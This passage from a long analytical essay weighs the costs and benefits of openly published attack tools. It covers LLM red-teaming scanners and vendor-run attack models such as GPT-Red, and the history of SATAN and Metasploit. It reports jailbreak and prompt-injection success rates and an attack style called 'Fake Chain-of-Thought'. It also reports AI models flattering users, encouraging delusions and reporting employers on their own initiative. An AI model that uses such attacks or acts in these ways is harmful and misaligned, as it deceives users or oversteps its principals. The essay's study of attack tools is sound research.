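Such a bias could be hard to spot. In an invented example, the office is choosing between chatbot A, whose maker also maintains the scanner, and chatbot B, from a competitor. Of 100 known attacks, 20 work only on A and another 20 work only on B. If the steward leaves out ten of the attacks that work on A, then A fails 10 of the remaining 90, or 11%, while B fails 20, or 22%. Every attack in the scanner is genuine and anyone can read its code, but readers can't tell from the code that ten attacks are missing.

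If a vendor that maintains an attack tool leaves out some attacks, anyone who knows them can contribute them or, if the vendor refuses, publish a fork that includes them. Mozilla's scanner, for example, adds Mozilla's own attacks to garak's code. However, outsiders can add only the attacks they have discovered, and a company that runs a popular chatbot sees far more of the chatbot's failures than anyone else does. In November 2026 OpenAI began giving four outside organisations access to assess its safeguards from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Such assessments could uncover omissions that nobody can find by reading a free tool's code.

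The gain from having one's own models look safe is clearest for OpenAI, which sells its models, and weaker for NVIDIA, which also sells chips to the makers of competing models. Selling tests and repairs also creates an incentive to find failures, since a customer whose scan finds nothing has little reason to buy more. OpenAI may have both incentives. It can sell more testing if Promptfoo finds failures in customers' applications, but it would rather not have those failures blamed on its models. If that affects Promptfoo, the bias might appear in how the tool explains failures rather than in how many it reports.

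The sample scan on garak's project page compares two OpenAI models so old that the scan probably predates NVIDIA's involvement, and it doesn't show how garak treats NVIDIA's own models. When Anthropic launched Petri, it tested 14 models on 111 scenarios, and its own new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic cautioned that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison.

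Anthropic published bad results for its other models. Claude Opus 3 was among the two worst for flattery and for encouraging users' delusions. In a separate experiment with seven models, Claude Opus 4.1 was the most inclined to report an employer's apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative, which Anthropic considers generally inappropriate for current systems, and GPT-5 was the least inclined. These results make deliberate selection less likely, but Sonnet 4.5 could still have had an advantage. Anthropic had already used automated auditors of this type to study its models, so it had more opportunity than most competitors to correct the behaviour that Petri measures.

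Tests that the vendors do not control have given mixed results. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques on each of four models. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on most harmful requests in a given area for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can evidently do well on an outside test, though this one used later models than Petri's launch did and looked for a different kind of failure.

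In another outside test, the security company Gray Swan found that prompt injections compromised NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, the worst result reported, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The best result was 2.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan develops benchmarks with NVIDIA, but it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes.

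A direct check for bias in garak would compare how Nemotron and other models rank in a garak scan with how they rank in an outside test of the same weaknesses. If Nemotron ranked much higher in the garak scan, that would suggest the tool favors NVIDIA's own model. None of these results include that comparison, so the suspicion of bias is reasonable but unproven.

A company can also influence a ranking by helping to decide which risks it considers, even if the company chooses none of the attacks. In December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for assessing and reducing risks in AI models. It includes a list of risks that NVIDIA developed with Microsoft. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, has built that list into its safety index. NVIDIA did at least develop the tools with partners from an industry alliance that the Linux Foundation now oversees.

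### Attacks that vendors keep to themselves

OpenAI has stronger attacks than it publishes. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, while the models defending against it earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks. OpenAI then tested it on a copy of an earlier contest in which people had attacked GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

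OpenAI, which owns Promptfoo, uses GPT-Red to train its own models. It will not release GPT-Red (SiliconANGLE, 2026) because criminals could use it, so Promptfoo users can't test a chatbot with OpenAI's best attacker. SiliconANGLE also reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over several messages.

Keeping GPT-Red's attacks secret probably doesn't make OpenAI's newest model look better than its competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and then failed on only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections. Other companies' models have had no such training, so OpenAI's model would probably score better than theirs if the attacks were published. Secrecy does prevent outsiders from checking OpenAI's figures. Withholding attacks is not in itself a sign of favouritism, since Mozilla also has undisclosed probes but no leading language model to protect.

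A maintainer could gain more by choosing when to publish attacks. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which presumably imitate a model's own reasoning. Their success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI added them to Promptfoo now, its latest model would have an advantage over models whose makers had never seen them. But security researchers often wait to publish a flaw until the maker has fixed it, so a delay could come from caution or self-interest.

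### What vendors can offer

Vendors can pay for work that volunteers would struggle to do. The AgentBreaker team found no suitable collection of attacks on agents for training its model. Building thousands of working agents would have taken too long, so the team had AI generate descriptions of 4,500 imitation agents and selected 1,000 that differed enough from one another. PyRIT also benefits from its owner's experience, since Microsoft's red team added features while testing the company's products before release.

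Promptfoo's founders gave similar reasons for selling their 23-person company. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo cite greater resources and access to OpenAI's research on the models themselves. This access may matter most for well-defended models. Using public techniques, FAR.AI found many ways to get past the safeguards on two models but none for the other two. Someone who knows how those safeguards work might have a better chance.

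The vendors' resources do not always reach their free tools. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest training runs of that type, but Promptfoo's users benefit only indirectly, through more robust OpenAI models. Similarly, Microsoft's attack-writing model comes with its Foundry service.

A vendor that builds a free tool into a paid product has a good reason to maintain it. Microsoft would inconvenience paying customers if it stopped maintaining PyRIT, and garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all had new releases in September or October 2026. But the reason lasts only while the vendor needs the tool. Microsoft had already replaced Counterfit for its work on generative AI, although it said the older tool remained useful for other kinds of machine learning.

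Promptfoo's users worry more specifically that OpenAI might neglect support for other companies' models. In a post quoted in CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*, D'Angelo promised that the project would keep supporting multiple providers and accepting contributions. If OpenAI broke that promise, the MIT licence would let anyone start a fork. The fork might find a sponsor sooner than the forks of Nessus did, since Promptfoo's project page names Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, as a user.

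## The argument that open tools arm unskilled attackers

Anyone can download an open attack tool, whether a volunteer, Rapid7 or OpenAI maintains it. Since at least 1995, critics have complained that this equips people who could never have made such a tool themselves. The complaint usually takes only a sentence, but it depends on four premises:

1. The tool lowers the skill or cost that an attack requires.
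2. Attackers use it.
3. They would have done less well without it.
4. The extra harm exceeds what defenders gain.

If all four premises are true, the tool's author should not release it to the public. Each premise needs its own evidence. For example, if a criminal breaks into an office file server with Metasploit, that shows attackers use the program, but they might have got in with something else.

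### The alarm over SATAN

In 1995 Dan Farmer, then in charge of network security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, and the Dutch programmer Wietse Venema finished a scanner called SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks). It queried a remote computer's network services, listed the weaknesses it found and explained how to fix them. The few similar scanners that existed were mostly commercial products for companies and governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995). Farmer and Venema planned to give theirs away on the internet.

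Critics compared SATAN to weapons. Mike Higgins, who led the US Defense Department's computer security team, said that releasing it was "like handing a gun to a 12-year-old". The consultant Donn Parker compared it to offering free rocket launchers at the local library, according to *Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995), an editorial in a programmers' magazine. Higgins and others asked Farmer to give the program only to a small group of responsible users, but he refused. In Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014), Farmer recalls that Silicon Graphics let him choose between releasing SATAN only to its customers, turning it into a company product, dropping it or leaving. He either left or, as newspapers reported at the time, was fired. Sun Microsystems, his previous employer, had rehired him by early May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sun Hires Satan Software Designer* (1995).

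The comparison to weapons was poor in one respect, because SATAN could not break into anything. Brown (1995) wrote in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* that every flaw it looked for was already public, but that the information was hard to find and collect, and in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look. SATAN therefore saved attackers research, but not the programming that Metasploit would later save them. SATAN's browser-based interface, which Farmer thinks was the first of its kind, also made it easier for beginners to use.

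Two days after SATAN's release, Christopher Klaus joked in a post to a security mailing list, *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995), that the internet was still there. He argued that SATAN was too cumbersome for unskilled attackers because it needed 32 megabytes of memory, the programming language Perl and a web browser. Leo Bicknell, writing from Virginia Tech, replied that every computer science undergraduate there had an account on a machine with all three. Wolfgang Ley, of the German research network's security team, noticed that Klaus ended by advertising his own free scanner, which was smaller and needed no extra programs. Ley asked who Klaus expected to use his scanner if those same qualities would attract attackers to SATAN.

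Ley's question exposes a weakness in the defence that a tool is too awkward for criminals to use. Changes that make a tool easier for an overworked administrator usually make it easier for an unskilled attacker too, so toolmakers gradually lose this defence as they improve their programs.

Klaus also wondered whether break-ins would increase. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, analysed 4,299 incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for computer break-ins. The number had risen by at least 41% every year since 1989, but it fell slightly in 1995, the year SATAN was released. Scanners of any kind appeared in only 2.6% of the incidents. These figures don't show the large increase that critics predicted, but they could hide a smaller one, because most records mention no tool and, as Howard warns, a single incident could involve one computer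 or hundreds. Farmer remarked in 2014 that "the Internet survived", but a tool can produce many extra victims without destroying the internet.

Before SATAN's release, the CERT Coordination Center (1995) examined a test version and published an advisory, so administrators had some warning. Virginia Tech was already using a program called Courtney to log SATAN scans. Bicknell expected almost every machine to be safe from SATAN's checks within a week. He was more afraid that people would write new modules for it and make them so easy to add that any novice could use them.

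### Metasploit's reception

Metasploit made it easy to add an attack, and its modules also carried out the break-in. Moore recalls that the response to version 2.0 in 2004 was "this is a crappy script kiddie tool". The two complaints in that insult conflict, because a really bad tool would do little for unskilled attackers. Experienced exploit writers could look down on Metasploit because they did not need it, so their contempt is weak evidence of how much it helped people who could not write exploits.

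Marcus Ranum, whose company sold network-monitoring software, had described such people four years earlier in *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), his column in the USENIX magazine *;login:*. (He also says he coined the term "script kiddie" in the early 1990s.) He noted that many suspects in recent denial-of-service cases, in which attackers flood a website until it stops responding, had downloaded and used programs they did not understand. This supports the premise that tools lower the skill an attack needs, although the attackers the police catch are probably less skilled than those who escape.

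The best objection to this premise is that a Metasploit user still has to find a target. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a 2019 blog post, adds that defenders can make insecure machines scarce. However, its own example of how attackers find insecure servers is scanning the internet, which free tools also make easy. An unskilled attacker with no particular target in mind can try an attack on thousands of addresses and keep those where it works. The objection is stronger when the attacker wants a particular target, such as one well-defended bank.

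The argument was still going in 2013, when the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, held a debate on whether penetration testing tools were useful or harmful. The debate's announcement, quoted in *Defending the honor of...penetration testing tools*, traced the tools "From SATAN in the 90's to Metasploit today".

### The dispute of 2019

By 2019 people called these programs *offensive security tools* (OSTs), meaning software published for authorised attack testing that criminals can also use. That year Andrew Thompson restarted the argument on Twitter and his blog. He worked for FireEye, whose Mandiant division investigated break-ins at other companies. In a message that Miessler reproduces, Thompson agreed that the tools help security and objected only to their "release on the public internet", a narrower position than many opponents assumed.

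Richard Bejtlich, formerly Mandiant's chief security officer, agreed with Thompson. His targets included Empire, a free program for controlling Windows machines after a break-in. He quoted a prediction by Empire's developers that it would remain a major threat in the hands of malware authors and *advanced persistent threats*, which are skilled groups that often work for governments. He then asked the developers why they were still updating it.

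Some of Thompson's opponents said they had never seen criminals use published tools. The blogger daniel-infosec answered in *Adding to the Dialogue* that one person's experience proves little, and that Thompson could draw on FireEye's records of break-ins. According to Thompson, for example, the group APT33 used Empire, Metasploit and Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows.

Outsiders could not check most of FireEye's records, and companies that can pay for an investigation are not typical victims. These problems make it hard to say how often attackers use published tools, but they hardly affect the simpler claim that attackers do use them, which even many defenders of publication accept. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* says that every such tool eventually reaches people who use it without authorisation. Litvak, who set out in 2020 to measure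 how much malware reused code from these tools, remarked in *The OST map* that neither side had offered much research.

### How much a tool adds

In *Utilitarian Nightmare* (2020), Caudill reduces the dispute to whether it is ethical to release tools that let attackers exploit vulnerabilities "they wouldn't otherwise be able to". His wording already contains the comparison behind uplift, which a formula makes exact:

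uplift = successful attacks with the tool − successful attacks without it

The comparison with and without the tool has to cover the same attackers, targets and period. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers each try once, and 2% succeed without the tool and 10% with it. They make 100 successful attacks instead of 20, so the uplift is 80 extra attacks. If another program would have given them a success rate of 8%, they would have made 80 successful attacks without the tool, and the uplift is only 20.

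In either case, an investigator who examined the break-ins would find 100 that involved the tool. That count shows that attackers use the tool, but not how much it adds, which depends on how many attacks would have happened without it. Bejtlich faces this problem in *Security community tools help intruders* when he discusses the most capable groups. He writes that nobody can be sure whether they set aside their own tools when a public one appeared or never had any.

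Uplift can also shrink over time. If the substitute appeared only halfway through the year, after half of the attempts, 10 of the first 500 attempts and 40 of the other 500 would have succeeded without the tool. The uplift would be 50. A toolmaker may be right that criminals would soon have written the same program, but the extra attacks that succeeded before then still count as uplift.

Amit Serper, another security researcher, gave the usual objection in his reply to Bejtlich. He wrote that if the skilled groups could not use Empire, they would create something unknown for themselves, as they often do. daniel-infosec calls this the most valid argument on the toolmakers' side and accepts that criminals would build replacements, but he points out that this would take time and money they now spend on something else. His answer is good for groups with small budgets but weaker for an intelligence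 service, which could probably do the extra work and still carry out most of the same attacks.

Serper's objection and the reply to it have little bearing on unskilled attackers, who by definition cannot write their own Empire. Their substitute for an open tool would be one they could find or buy. *Misconceptions* gives the example of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool whose maker vets its customers, and claims, without giving figures, that most Cobalt Strike servers on the internet run pirated copies. SATAN leaked before its release, when the hacker Kevin Mitnick stole an early copy. Such leaks reduce the uplift from open publication, but not to zero, because a pirated copy is harder to find and may contain malware.

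Toolmakers also point to each other's tools as substitutes. Suppose the program with the 8% success rate in the invented example is also an open tool. Removing only the better program would prevent 20 attacks, and removing only the weaker one would prevent none, because everyone would still use the better one. Removing both would prevent 80. So each toolmaker can truthfully say that their own program adds little, even though the two programs together add 80 attacks.

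This explains some of the confusion in 2019. A developer deciding whether to publish one more tool can reasonably assume that the existing ones will stay available. But Thompson and Bejtlich were criticising the general practice of publishing, so pointing to tools that are already published does not answer them. They need to compare the present with a world in which security researchers published none of these tools and attackers had only what would circulate anyway. Moore's defence, that most Metasploit modules reworked exploits that were already public, supports publishing a single tool much better than it supports the general practice.

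### More attackers, cheaper attacks and harder attribution

Bejtlich's article separates three harms that people often run together. They affect different attackers, and an objection to one may leave the others untouched.

Bejtlich argues that a few leading groups attack only a limited number of targets, but once researchers publish a technique, every criminal can use it against everyone. According to *Misconceptions*, the author of Mimikatz, a program that can extract Windows passwords, published it only after someone had stolen it from him at a conference in Russia. Publication made it available to everyone else, and IBM says it became a staple of state-backed intrusions almost immediately.

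A tool can also attract people who would never have attempted an attack without it. If 200 newcomers joined the 1,000 attackers in the example, and 10% of them succeeded too, there would be 120 successful attacks, compared with 20 without the tool, and the uplift would rise from 80 to 100. Comparing only success rates would miss the attacks added by newcomers.

Open tools make attacks cheaper even for groups that could write their own, because researchers bear the cost of development. Defenders have long tried to make intrusions more expensive, so Bejtlich finds it perverse that penetration testers now fund much of the attackers' research. He also claims that public researchers have matched or overtaken most of the leading attack groups. If so, publication may give even capable attackers better tools than they would have built themselves.

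However, security products are more likely to recognise a public tool. *Misconceptions* describes a trade-off for attackers, in which a free program saves work but raises the risk of detection unless they modify it. Lower costs therefore increase harm only if attackers spend what they save on more or better attacks. Suppose a group succeeds in 30 of 100 attacks with its own tool and in 25 of 100 with a public one. It might still choose the public tool if the savings paid for another 50 attacks, because it would then succeed about 37 times. If it switched but launched no extra attacks, it would succeed only 25 times, and publication would have protected a few victims.

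Open tools make attacks harder to attribute, because investigators sometimes identify an attacker by its tools. If only one of ten suspected groups has the program they found, they have a strong clue, but if eight of the ten use Metasploit, finding it rules out only two. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019), an outline of the arguments, adds that public tools are deniable and semi-disposable. A group has to replace a secret program once investigators find it, but it loses very little when they find a free one.

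Open tools can make attacks harder to attribute even when the uplift is zero, because the same attacks succeed and only the investigation becomes harder. This matters most for governments that want to indict or sanction someone. *Misconceptions* answers that investigators should use other evidence, such as the servers an attacker controls. That is sensible, but investigators have still lost a clue. Harder attribution is also the one harm that grows simply because a tool is popular, since an unskilled attacker who uses Metasploit unmodified might be mistaken for any of thousands of others.

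### Harm and benefit to different people

Even a large uplift to unskilled attackers does not settle whether to publish a tool, because defenders use the tools too. SpecterOps, a security company that publishes attack tools, says in *A Push Toward Transparency* (2018) that releases help other security teams understand a technique and build on it. Another benefit in scriptjunkie's outline is that people with little money can learn the trade and show what they can do. Bejtlich says he could probably accept all the usual arguments about benefits without giving up his main point, because the benefits and the harm fall on different organisations. A company that hires penetration testers learns from their tools, while another may first encounter the same tools in a real attack. He cites a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 35% of organisations with a chief information officer had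 no security staff.

Ranum made the same complaint in 2000, writing about average users harmed by other people's efforts to improve security. Farmer had argued that fear of SATAN would make administrators repair their systems. He expected that "a great number of systems will get hammered" and regretted it, but saw no other way. Ranum replied by citing Farmer's own survey, carried out after SATAN's release, which found known holes in the web servers of more than 60% of the sites examined. The pressure had not worked nearly well enough, although the share might have been higher without SATAN.

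Farmer's defence is hard to reconcile with Moore's. A new tool would put little new pressure on administrators if criminals already had everything they needed. If the tool frightens administrators because it makes attacks much easier, it probably gives attackers substantial help. A toolmaker can hold both positions only by arguing that administrators respond to publicity instead of actual danger, or that the tool's main benefit is to show them what to fix.

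Ranum wrote that in nearly every case a program can check for a flaw and tell the owner to upgrade, without attacking anything. He also criticised Nmap's options for evading firewalls and hiding its scans, arguing that an authorised tester has nothing to hide. But a tester who wants to know whether an organisation would notice an intruder has to behave like one, and a scanner that reads a version number can be wrong about whether the flaw is present. Ranum's argument is stronger against programs that only flood websites than against Nmap or Metasploit.

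In the invented example, publication prevents more attacks than it causes if the resulting repairs stop more than 80 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If attackers already had the substitute, that threshold falls to 20. Miessler therefore favours more tools where organisations can learn from them, but would discuss controls where the tools are so advanced, or the victims so helpless, that nobody can. Bejtlich sees no point in asking researchers to keep their work private, but asks them to publish ways to detect and block each new tool along with it. Companies without security staff would benefit only if their software suppliers built in those defences.

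## What attack data show about public exploit tools

Several researchers have studied offensive security tools using records of real attacks, such as network traffic, malware samples and lists of the flaws that criminals exploit. These records can show that attackers use a tool, but they do not measure its uplift directly, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have succeeded without it. The studies therefore compare, for example, the days before and after a module's release, or flaws with and without public exploit code. Any difference they find is evidence of uplift only if nothing else explains it.

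### Open tools in the hands of known groups

In *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), Litvak explains how he looked for open attack code inside malware. He compiled dozens of open libraries in many configurations, recorded the resulting machine code patterns, and searched for them in the malware database of his employer, the security company Intezer. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way against thousands of samples from known groups, and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports, for a total of 109. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129.

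Criminal gangs and government-linked groups both used the tools. The most popular were remote-control programs such as Empire and libraries that load malicious code directly into a computer's memory. Some groups pasted in code they barely understood, while others adapted the code or used it sparingly within their own programs.

Litvak's map covers only groups that security companies had already written about. It connects tools to these groups, but it doesn't show how often a group used a tool or whether its attacks would have failed without it. For two years, the espionage group Turla had used Metasploit to get its first foothold in a network. Litvak told The Daily Swig that if an attack failed, Turla could withdraw and leave behind only traces of a program that anyone might use. A group that can write its own tools may gain little from Metasploit except this disguise.

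The tools that attackers rarely used are more informative about uplift. Few groups used open programs for stealing passwords, and Litvak believed this was because underground forums offered better ones. Withdrawing the open versions would probably have changed little. Attackers also rarely used open tools that required a deeper understanding, even powerful ones. This suggests that lack of skill limits many attackers and that easy tools help them more than difficult ones. Litvak therefore advised toolmakers to make their programs complicated on purpose.

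Other counts of use have the same limitation. IT Services Hungary's *Cybercriminals are using security tools to facilitate attacks* reports that the intelligence company Recorded Future found that Metasploit and the commercial tool Cobalt Strike ran more than a quarter of the malware control servers deployed in one year. If investigators recognise well-known tools more easily than private ones, the true share was lower. More recently, hackers tied to two ransomware operations, Fog and Akira, adopted AdaptixC2, according to The Hacker News. AdaptixC2 is an open remote-control tool released in August 2024 by an author who describes himself as a penetration tester. Criminals evidently still adopt new open tools, although these groups were already operating without this one.

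### The rush after a new Metasploit module

The honeypot study by Ramirez-Silva and Dacier comes closer to measuring the effect of a release. A *honeypot* is a decoy machine with no real users, so almost anything that contacts it is suspicious. The study used almost four years of traffic from about 50 sites in 30 countries, with three decoy addresses at each site. The traffic had already been sorted into about 150,000 clusters of attacking addresses that had behaved similarly.

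The researchers ran Metasploit's attacks against their own decoys and recorded about 4,000 traffic signatures, mainly the ports an attack contacted and the number of packets it sent. About 19,000 clusters matched a signature. Many of these matches were surely false, since a worm might contact the same port with the same number of packets. The researchers therefore kept only the clusters whose activity rose around the release of the matching module and whose busiest day fell within five days of that release, which left about 700.

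Activity in these clusters peaked one day after release and had mostly ended a day or two later. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected activity from unskilled attackers to build more slowly, over days or weeks, as news of a module spread. They concluded that the users were organised people who watched for new modules and probably had networks of hijacked computers ready to try them on.

Part of this pattern comes from the filter, which would have discarded a cluster if interest in the module grew slowly and peaked on day ten. The researchers thus removed much of the slow activity they expected from unskilled attackers, then took its absence as evidence that the attackers were organised.

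However, the filter does not fully explain the results. If the clusters' busiest days had fallen at random over four years (about 1,460 days), each would have had an 11/1,460 chance of landing in a given 11-day window. About 143 of the 19,000 clusters would then have passed the filter by chance, but the researchers found nearly five times as many. This estimate is rough because attacks are not spread evenly over time. Random peaks would also have been scattered across all 11 days, but the observed peaks were concentrated around the day after release.

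A second, less convincing search accepted clusters that peaked around any later release of the whole framework, and added about 1,300. With as many as seven such dates per module, up to about 965 of them could be due to chance. The two largest bursts came one and two days before a release, each from a single module. The researchers take bursts like these as a sign that people used some exploits before publication, but coincidence is at least as likely, because modules in this search had already appeared in an earlier version.

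As a check, the researchers dropped the rule about the busiest day and looked for clusters that first appeared within two days of a release. Activity was again concentrated just after the release. This is better evidence for a brief rush, but it rests on only 80 more clusters. Also, a later attack that looked slightly different would have formed a new cluster and been excluded.

The honeypots also missed most of what an unskilled attacker might do. Someone who used Metasploit against one school's file server would never have contacted a honeypot. The study therefore covers people who swept large parts of the internet, and even they may have been unskilled, because Metasploit's command line makes it easy to repeat an attack on many addresses. The results support the claim that a new module could set off attacks within a day, but not the claim that unskilled attackers stayed away.

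The rush of attacks alone also does not show how much the modules helped attackers, because some of these attackers could have used the public exploits that, by Moore's account, most modules came from. The decoys were also too simple to show how many attacks would have succeeded against real machines.

### Head starts of 47 and 98 days

*Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020) examined how attacks spread, using 473 flaws that attackers had exploited out of more than 18,000 published in 2019. Kenna Security, which sold software that helped companies decide which flaws to repair first, commissioned the study from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Much of the attack data came from Fortinet, a maker of firewalls and other security devices.

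The researchers divided the flaws by whether exploit code appeared before or after the patch, the software maker's fix. For each flaw, they traced exploitation attempts from the first organisation that detected one to the last. These attempts spread an average of 47 days earlier when the code came before the patch than when it came after.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) extended the study to almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, of which attackers had exploited 3.7%. The difference grew to 98 days, with a median of 90. The analysts warned against making much of the increase, because the two curves move further apart over time, so a longer study will find a larger average. The 98 days is a difference between two groups of flaws and does not measure how far attackers are ahead of defenders, although Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes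 a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* described it that way.

After volume 6, Cyentia's co-founder Jay Jacobs was cautious about the cause, suggesting in Duo Security's *Public Exploits Give Attackers a Head Start* that published code might help defenders notice attacks already under way. Volume 7 tested this. Sensors recognise an attack by its *signature*, a description of what to look for, so attacks already in progress should show up as soon as a signature arrives. For 17% of exploited flaws, the first detection came on the signature's first day, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all detected exploitation. Signatures also tended to arrive later when exploit code preceded the patch. Earlier detection is therefore a poor explanation for most of the 98 days.

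The analysts also rejected the idea that early exploit code speeds up repairs, and then claimed to have ruled out every other explanation. They had not considered one that follows from counting time from the day of the patch. Suppose attacks always start 60 days after a flaw becomes public. If the patch comes out the same day the flaw becomes public, attacks start 60 days after the patch. If exploit code comes out that day instead and the patch follows 50 days later, attacks start only 10 days after the patch. The attacks then appear to come 50 days earlier, although the attackers did nothing differently. Users are worse off in the second case because they have less time to install the patch, but the cause is the late patch and not necessarily the code.

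For Metasploit, the 98-day figure matters mainly when a module comes out before the patch. In volume 6, only about 24% of exploit code came out that early. The 98-day figure doesn't estimate the harm from a module whose author waited for the patch.

### Many exploited flaws, but most of the attacks

Volume 7 reports that about two-thirds of the flaws attackers exploited had no public exploit code, yet the flaws with code attracted far more attacks. The percentages below, worked out from Kenna Security's totals, cover all the flaws in the study.

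| | Attackers exploited it | No exploitation detected |
|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| No public code found | 2.4% | 91.1% |

Attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of those without it. They can exploit many flaws without special code, sometimes by typing a harmful database command into a web form. They can also write exploits privately or buy them.

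However, the number of exploited flaws is a poor guide to the number of attacks, because most exploited flaws attract very few. In volume 6, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks on the typical exploited flaw, while one in three detected attacks on the most widely attacked flaw. Kenna Security found nearly 15 times as much exploitation of flaws with public code as of flaws without it, across six times as many organisations. The report doesn't make clear whether the 15 is an average per flaw or a comparison of totals. The third of exploited flaws with public code drew about 88% of the activity in the first case and about 94% in the second. Help Net Security confused flaws with attacks when it wrote that two-thirds of "exploitations" had no published code.

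Even so, public code may not have caused the extra attacks, because researchers and criminals tend to pick the same flaws. In an invented example, criminals attack each of 20 attractive flaws 1,000 times and each of 80 unattractive ones 10 times, whatever anyone publishes. Researchers write exploits for 18 of the attractive flaws and 12 of the others. The 30 flaws with public code average 604 attacks and the other 70 average about 38, a ratio of nearly 16, although publication caused none of the attacks.

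Volume 7 made the comparison somewhat fairer by including only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and the ratio rose to nearly 30. The original difference is therefore less likely to come from comparing different types of flaw, but some flaws of this type are still much more attractive to attackers than others. According to the first report in the series, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, detections increased fivefold when exploit code came out. This before-and-after comparison avoids comparing different flaws, but the code may come out just when the flaw is in the news, and it also makes detection signatures easier to write.

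Other results suggest a weaker effect. In volume 6, attacks on flaws with public code began before the code came out about 21% of the time, so in those cases the code cannot have prompted the first attacks. In volume 7, Apple's products had one of the highest shares of flaws with public code, but the share that attackers exploited did not follow the general pattern. The analysts call the overall relationship "fairly loose". *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) also cites research by Mitra and Ransbotham in which even untimely disclosure of flaws did not seem to increase the volume of attacks.

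Most of the recorded activity was attempted attacks rather than break-ins. A sensor can record an attack on a program the organisation doesn't have, and some of the attackers were penetration testers. If a free module lets thousands of people try an exploit on machines that already have the patch, attempts will increase much faster than successes.

Publication probably accounts for some of the fifteenfold difference, because working code saves attackers effort and the fivefold increase also suggests an effect. But the fifteenfold figure is not an estimate of how much publication helped attackers. The studies also count both rough proofs of concept and finished Metasploit modules as exploit code, so they can't show how much Metasploit added by repairing other people's exploits.

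Kenna had a commercial interest in some of these results. Its customers paid to learn which few flaws needed urgent repair, and the reports found that most flaws never need it and that public code helps identify those that do. These findings would help Kenna whether or not the code caused the attacks, so its commercial interest gives no particular reason to doubt their direction. But Kenna also supplied the data, and other researchers would need access to it to repeat the analysis.

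### Exploits for rent

How much free exploit code helps attackers depends partly on what they would otherwise pay. Luca Allodi's *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) describes a Russian criminal market that he watched for years. He gained access in 2011, lost it when the market expelled inactive members, and spent more than six months building a reputation in related forums to get back in.

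Sellers there offered exploits individually or in kits. A kit handles the whole attack, from directing victims to a malicious website to installing the malware, so it replaces much of the same skill as Metasploit. Renting one for three weeks cost $694 on average, compared with $2,973 for a package of standalone exploits. The cheap kits used older exploits, half of which targeted flaws that had been public for more than nine months when the exploits reached the market.

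An unskilled attacker with a few hundred dollars could therefore buy a substitute for free tools, which reduces the uplift from those tools. But Allodi estimates that when an exploit's price doubled, the odds of finding widespread attacks with it halved. If higher prices put attackers off, free exploits should attract more of them. The estimate is again a correlation, and older exploits were both cheaper and better known. It also comes from one market where nothing was free.

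Allodi and colleagues offer an explanation for why criminals often ignore new exploits. They assume that an attacker pays a large cost to prepare an exploit and then little to keep using it. If *N* machines are in reach and a fraction *θ* of them have the flaw, the number still open to attack after time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *Nθ*e^(−*λt*),

where *λ* is the rate at which owners install the patch. In an invented case, 100,000 machines have the flaw and owners repair 90% of them within six months. After three months about 32,000 are still open. An attacker whose old exploit works on that many machines has little reason to buy another.

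The model predicts that attackers who target many machines will adopt new exploits slowly and prefer simple ones. The researchers tested it on two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec and found the predicted pattern. Allodi's earlier article cites research in which attackers used the same exploits for as long as two or three years before replacing them on a large scale. This is compatible with the rush that Ramirez-Silva and Dacier saw, because a few people can try every new module while most criminals keep using what they have.

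The model also suggests how a public module could cause uplift. If someone else has already done the hard work, an attacker benefits from switching sooner, while more machines are still unpatched. A module for a flaw that most owners have patched would add much less.

These findings apply to attacks on large numbers of machines. Allodi notes that field data generally come from such untargeted attacks, in which the attacker uses a fixed set of exploits on whoever is vulnerable. An attacker targeting one company chooses exploits to suit it and may leave almost no trace in these data.

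### What EPSS learns from a Metasploit module

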